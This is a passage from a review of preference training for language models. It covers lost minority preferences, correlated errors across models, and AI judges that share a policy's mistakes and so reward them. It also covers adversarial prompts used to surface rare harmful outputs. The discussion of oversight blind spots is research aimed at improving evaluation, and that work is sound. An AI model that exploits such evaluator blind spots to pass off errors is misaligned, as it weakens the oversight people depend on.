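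Agarwal and colleagues built a dataset from survey responses, with pairs designed to contrast in values. After DPO, the models for five countries kept only about 18% of the variation between the countries' real profiles, compared with 30% after SFT. So even when varied candidates reveal differences in people's values, the trained model may not preserve them.

*MixDPO* (2026) uses Community Alignment and PRISM to test a version of DPO for people with different preferences. *PEARL* (2026) describes a method for adapting to users whose preferences partly change. The method beat a simpler one by 2.3 points for users who had seen the most varied candidates and by 1.0 point for those who had seen the least varied. Neither paper repeats the learning experiment with human choices in place of the AI judge's.

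### Unrecorded and overridden preferences

Movva and colleagues distinguish the preferences a dataset can measure from those its annotators express. In the grief example, a set of four secular replies cannot measure a preference for religious ones. If the set includes a religious reply and 40% of people choose it over a secular one, the data records their preference. Training can still override it, because the usual objective can turn a small majority among annotators into near-unanimity in the model's replies.

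*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes a similar case, in which training overrides the preference of the 40% of annotators who want answers with caveats. These annotators could already choose such answers, so more varied candidates would not help them.

To recover an unrecorded preference, developers need new candidates and new judgments. For an overridden one, they can use existing data if they kept each person's choices. They could train separate reward models for different groups, or learn individual weights, as Movva and colleagues did for Community Alignment's annotators. But developers often reduce several people's choices to a majority vote before training, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. A 60/40 split then looks the same as a unanimous choice, and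 the minority's preference is lost.

A narrow set of candidate answers can also distort the preferences that the data does record. Halpern and colleagues describe an ideal case with unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each answer any score. In that case, training with the Bradley-Terry loss makes the model rank answers by their average chance of beating the other candidates.

Suppose a grieving user could get a secular reply, a religious reply or a list of support groups. In direct comparisons, 60% of people prefer the secular reply to the religious one, and 60% prefer the secular reply to the list. The religious reply beats the list 75% of the time. With one candidate of each kind, the secular reply wins 60% of its comparisons on average and the religious one wins 57.5%.

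Now suppose the model produces three near-copies of the list. The secular reply still averages 60%, but the religious one rises to 66% and gets the higher reward. The ranking changes only because the model repeated itself. People's preferences are the same, and a majority still prefers the secular reply when the two appear together.

### When a single answer is better

On some questions, most clearly those about facts and safety, developers have good reason to train a model to give everyone the same answer even when they know people disagree. Movva and colleagues found that users of LMArena, a public site for comparing models, strongly disliked refusals and often favoured toxic answers instead. Developers would be right to override that preference. Relabelling the harmful examples raised the safety score on a test of reward models by 37% without lowering overall performance.

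Agarwal and colleagues note that matching some countries' average values could require a model to endorse unequal rights to work for men and women. They leave open whether this would be faithful representation or harmful bias. Adapting to a national average can also stereotype individuals. For example, a grieving user in a mostly religious country may not be religious, and might find a reply about faith upsetting.

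For everyday requests, one default answer may suit many people. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, participants in all five countries chose Llama's default more often than chance, even when shown several alternatives. Dierking and colleagues consider a narrow default acceptable as long as the model changes its answer when it learns more about the user. For example, an assistant might suggest a recipe with meat but should offer a vegan one once the user says they are vegan.

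One proposed method avoids a single default on contested questions by letting developers choose how often each perspective should appear. Training then maximises reward while keeping the model close to that mix. In theory, reward still determines which answers the model gives within each perspective, but not how common each perspective is. In a test, the method improved reward on one value dimension and brought the mix of views on another closer to its target. Someone still has to decide whether the mix should match the population, give each view equal space or exclude some views, and a survey of people's preferences cannot settle that.

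Developers can show judges varied candidates without making the finished model's replies equally varied. For example, the model could give a grieving user a neutral reply by default and a religious one if the user mentions their faith. To learn which religious replies are good, developers would still need people to compare several of them.

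## Where answers are hard to check, does narrow output blind the evaluator?

Narrow output can hide mistakes from an evaluator who cannot solve the task, because comparing two candidates that share a mistake does not reveal it. Studies have found that different models often make the same mistakes, and there is some evidence that people question an answer more when another one contradicts it. None of these studies tests whether a judge misses more errors when a policy loses diversity.

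Suppose a user asks whether they owe tax on an inherited flat they have just sold. The correct answer is yes, but the judge is not a tax expert. If one candidate answer is yes and the other is no, the judge knows one is wrong and can look up the rule. If both are no, nothing alerts the judge to the error, so they will probably pick the clearer or friendlier answer, and training then makes that wrong answer more likely.

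### How many pairs reveal a mistake?

Suppose each of two candidates is wrong 30% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right in 49% of pairs, both are wrong in 9%, and exactly one is wrong in the remaining 42%. If their errors always coincide, no pair contains exactly one wrong answer. A standard formula, which Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, apply to AI judges, covers the cases in between:

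P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors. With both rates at 30%, exactly one answer is wrong in 42% × (1 − ρ) of pairs:

| Error correlation ρ | Both right | Exactly one wrong | Both wrong | If one is wrong, chance that the other is too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.0% | 42.0% | 9.0% | 30% |
| 0.2 | 53.2% | 33.6% | 13.2% | 44% |
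| 0.5 | 59.5% | 21.0% | 19.5% | 65% |
| 0.8 | 65.8% | 8.4% | 25.8% | 86% |
| 1 | 70.0% | 0% | 30.0% | 100% |

When both candidates come from the same policy, the correlation ρ between their errors depends on how the policy's errors are spread over prompts. If the policy has a 30% chance of failing on each prompt, two samples fail independently and ρ is 0. If it always fails on 30% of prompts and never on the others, ρ is 1. Narrowing raises ρ because it makes the policy more likely to repeat the same answer to a given prompt.

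A narrower model can make fewer mistakes while also making fewer of them visible in comparisons. For example, a model might be wrong 10% of the time on three quarters of prompts and 90% of the time on the rest, with only one possible wrong answer to each prompt. Its overall error rate is 30%, and 18% of the pairs sampled from it contain exactly one wrong answer. If training makes it always give its most common answer, the error rate falls to 25%, but no pair contains exactly one wrong answer, so comparisons can't expose the remaining mistakes.

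Those figures are hypothetical, but repeated runs of AI agents suggest that something similar happens on hard tasks. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) compared 8,000 runs by four models. When a model took at most two different sequences of actions on a task, it was right 82–87% of the time, but only 41–65% of the time when it took four or more. On hard tasks, however, 52 of the 61 consistent cases were wrong. The study measured the consistency of actions, not of final answers, and its loose text matching may have marked some right answers as wrong.

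### Does disagreement help people catch mistakes?

In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) asked 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. The participants then read one, two or three AI-written passages and answered again. Some passages gave the correct answer, the United Kingdom, and others gave Germany. Among participants whose first answer was correct, 15 of 16 switched to Germany after reading two or three passages that all named Germany. When one of three passages gave the correct answer, 11 of 16 switched.

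This difference fits the argument, but one at least as large would arise by chance about one time in six. However, participants were also less likely to correct a mistake when the passages disagreed. Among those who started with a wrong answer, 25 of 26 adopted the right one when two or three passages all gave it, but only 27 of 38 did when one of three passages disagreed. A dissenting answer thus seems to make people less willing to follow the majority, whether or not the majority is right.

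Lee and colleagues also tested how well people understood the passages. When they adjusted for how many passages were correct and which came first, disagreement improved understanding for people who read two passages but had no clear effect for those who read three. This is mildly encouraging for pairwise comparison, but all of these results come from a single question.

Contradictions within one answer can also warn people. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions and answers from a fictional AI model. People agreed with wrong answers 83% of the time when the explanation was consistent and 70% of the time when it contradicted itself. One such answer claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the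 continent. Only three of the 12 wrong explanations contained a contradiction, and the researchers had not assigned the contradictions to questions at random, so those three questions may have been easier.

The experiment also shows that when people miss an error, they reward an answer for having an explanation. On a seven-point scale, they rated the justification for wrong answers at 2.81 without an explanation and 5.51 with one. Right answers with an explanation got 5.52, so on average people gave no extra credit when the explanation supported a correct answer.

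If two candidates share a mistake, evaluators would therefore probably prefer the one with the fuller explanation. This is an inference, because the participants rated single answers and never chose between two wrong ones. Style can also matter when the answers disagree. In Lee and colleagues' study, one participant who noticed the conflict chose the passage that seemed more "fluent".

### Do different models fail on different questions?

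Developers can collect candidate answers from several models, but this exposes mistakes only if the models fail on different questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choices. In a collection of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

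Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more mistakes. So did more accurate models, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture. Still, when two of the 71 models were both wrong, they gave different answers 40% of the time, which would give a judge comparing them at least a reason to be suspicious.

Comparing error patterns requires a correction for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will be right together or wrong together on 82% of questions even if their errors are independent. The usual correction is

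similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

so an observed agreement of 91% gives a similarity of 0.5. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, extended this measure to count different wrong answers as disagreement and to use the probability a model gives each option. Across 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Harder questions raised the similarity only slightly. The evidence that shared errors grow with capability is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they grow with difficulty.

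Gorbett and colleagues measured how often a second model exposes the first one's mistakes. They gave 15 open models true and false claims, and used simple classifiers called probes to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. When the more accurate model in a pair rated a false claim as true, the other model's verdict differed only about 40% of the time.

Pairing models from different families helped little. With one type of probe, it lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. In the example where each candidate is wrong 30% of the time, a fall in correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would raise the share of pairs with exactly one wrong answer from 27% to 31%.

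Models can also be confident in the mistakes they share. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found 15 questions that both GPT-4.1 and a small Claude model answered wrongly. The two models chose the same wrong option on ten of them, about twice as many as expected by chance, and both had high confidence in those answers. The sample is tiny, and some questions may have had faulty answer keys.

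Other results are more reassuring. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) tested four models from different families on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and on several sets of maths problems. All four agreed on a wrong answer for only 6 of 198 science questions and none of 530 maths problems. In one of the six, they all gave an energy per mole when the answer key expected it per gram. Any two of the models must have shared mistakes at least this often, since every mistake shared by all four is also shared by each pair.

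Nobody can check a forecast when it is made, so forecasting is a relevant test, though not an ideal one. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini over 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Error correlation can exaggerate the problem, because two forecasters who correctly give an event a 60% chance will have identical errors whether or not it happens, even though neither has made a mistake.

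### Judges that share the model's mistakes

Even when exactly one candidate is wrong, the comparison fails if the judge marks the wrong one as better. Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading other models. The grader overrated weaker models because it marked mistakes it shared with them as correct, and it underrated stronger models because it marked some of their right answers as wrong. In preference training, a judge like this would presumably reward the mistakes it shares with the policy and discourage answers that correct them.

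Goel and colleagues found a similar bias when nine AI judges graded written answers without a key. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted 71% of answers from a much smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from a large Llama model. Yet the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, at 51% against 41%. Across all the judges, scores correlated at 0.84 on average with how closely a model's mistakes resembled the judge's own. After a correction for the models' accuracy, the correlations were between 0.35 and 0.65, so differences in accuracy don't fully explain the scores.

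Using a panel of judges helps less than its size suggests. The effective number of independent judges in a panel of n is roughly

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges built from open models, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, at 92% on average, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three were worth only about 1.4. On 300 comparisons from a safety dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, their average accuracy was 71% and the correlation was 0.60. A majority vote among them scored 68%, slightly worse than the average judge.

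*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar result. All nine judges were wrong on the same 5.1% of items, which would almost never have happened if their errors had been independent. Changing the type of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that ordinary language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialised grading model.

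Some of this correlation may come from wrong reference labels. If 5% of the labels were wrong and each judge independently made a mistake on 4% of pairs, the judges would appear to be 91% accurate with an error correlation of 0.51, close to the results for GPT, Claude and Grok. Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10% of labels and found that the correlation barely changed, but they report this for the open models, which made many more mistakes of their own. The high correlations between leading models are therefore weaker evidence of shared blind spots than they appear.

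Preference-style training alone does not seem to explain the correlation. When Hossain and colleagues used GRPO to train judges based on three open models, the average error correlation fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. The experiment was small and covered only judges, so it doesn't show whether preference training makes a policy's candidates share more mistakes.

### Close pairs and disputed ratings

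If narrowing leaves only small differences between candidates, feedback also depends on how well a judge can rank similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended requests, and 25 judgments for each of 500 pairs. They compared these with scores from six reward models and four AI judges, and with the probabilities that 56 language models assigned to the answers. All three measures followed the average human rating less closely when answers were similar in quality or when people disagreed about them. Llama 2's reward models likewise did little better than chance on near-ties.

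The correlations could be weaker even if the judges did not get worse. Suppose a judge's score is an answer's true quality plus a random error, and quality and error vary equally. The correlation between score and quality is then 0.71. If quality varies half as much but the errors stay the same size, the correlation falls to 0.45. Disputed answers have a related problem, because an average of 25 conflicting ratings is a less precise target than an average of 25 similar ones.

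The cause may not matter much for training. A reward model that gives different scores to answers people like equally well will push the policy towards the higher-scoring one. But the requests in this study had no single right answer, so the study cannot show whether judges overlook factual errors that both candidates share.

### When more variety would not help

Karouzos and colleagues found that Olmo 3's Think model kept more of its diversity on hard geometry than on school maths. This is some evidence against the idea that narrowing is worst where people most need a second opinion, but a problem that is hard to solve can still be easy to check. A program can mark a difficult geometry problem if it has the answer, while a short claim about tax law may need an expert to check it.

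Varied answers also do not help a judge who cannot tell which one is right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 98.4% of questions got a correct answer from at least one of 15 models. The best single model scored 90.5%, but a majority vote of all 15 scored only 84.3%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so the wrong answer often won the vote.

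The value of variety thus depends on the judge. If a share m of pairs contains exactly one wrong answer, and the judge picks the right one with probability c, then the number of correct choices minus the number of wrong ones, per 100 comparisons, is

100 · m · (2c − 1)

| Judge's accuracy on such pairs | Errors independent (m = 42%) | Error correlation 0.5 (m = 21%) |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | −8.4 | −4.2 |
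| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | +8.4 | +4.2 |
| 80% | +25.2 | +12.6 |

Doubling the share of useful pairs doubles the training signal, but raising the judge's accuracy from 60% to 80% triples it. A judge prone to the same error as the policy may be right less than half the time, and more varied candidates then train the policy toward the wrong answer faster.

Developers may therefore gain more by giving the judge better ways to check. When Kim, Vaughan and colleagues added source links to wrong answers that had no explanations, people's agreement with those answers fell from 78% to 68%. Most participants never opened a link. Those who did were more often right, although more careful people may also be more likely to click.

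Gorbett and colleagues tested a check that needs neither an expert nor varied candidates. They asked models about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether 61 is larger than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. After they corrected for models' tendency to say yes, the check exposed 30% to 78% of the false claims that two models had both accepted, depending on the dataset. The check cannot catch a model that consistently takes the wrong side. They found that using a more accurate reader was the best way to detect such errors, and that reading the two models' internal activity together was no better than reading one model's.

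### Rare harmful behaviour

A judge can often recognise a dangerous answer. Developers want every answer to be safe, so uniformity is part of the goal. But as a model becomes safer, comparisons between its answers include fewer unsafe ones for a reward model to learn from.

If one answer in 10,000 is harmful and harmful answers occur independently, about one pair in 5,000 contains exactly one harmful answer. Collecting 1,000 such pairs would take about 5 million comparisons. Developers reduce this number by using adversarial prompts, which people or other models write to provoke harmful answers. If these prompts raised the rate of harmful answers to 10%, 18% of pairs would contain exactly one, and about 5,600 comparisons would be enough.

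Meta's developers used adversarial prompts to collect safety comparisons for Llama 2, and 18% of these comparisons paired a safe answer with an unsafe one. It is reasonable to infer that harmful examples become scarcer over successive rounds, but the 18% figure covers all the safety comparisons together, so it does not show whether the share fell as the model improved.

The best way to find failures depends on how they are distributed. An average rate of one in 10,000 could mean that every prompt has a small chance of producing a harmful answer, in which case sampling more answers to ordinary prompts will eventually produce one. It could also mean that one prompt in 10,000 produces a harmful answer every time. Sampling more answers to other prompts would then not reveal the failure, and the evaluator would have to find the prompt that triggers it.

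When a prompt always triggers the harmful behaviour, narrow output is a problem again because both candidates are harmful. A judge who must choose between them can only reward the less harmful or better written one. Developers need a safe answer from another model or a person to show the policy what it should have done. Nobody has to find a rare answer among thousands of samples, but someone still has to think of the right prompt, because a failure that nobody tries to provoke is unlikely to appear in the comparisons.
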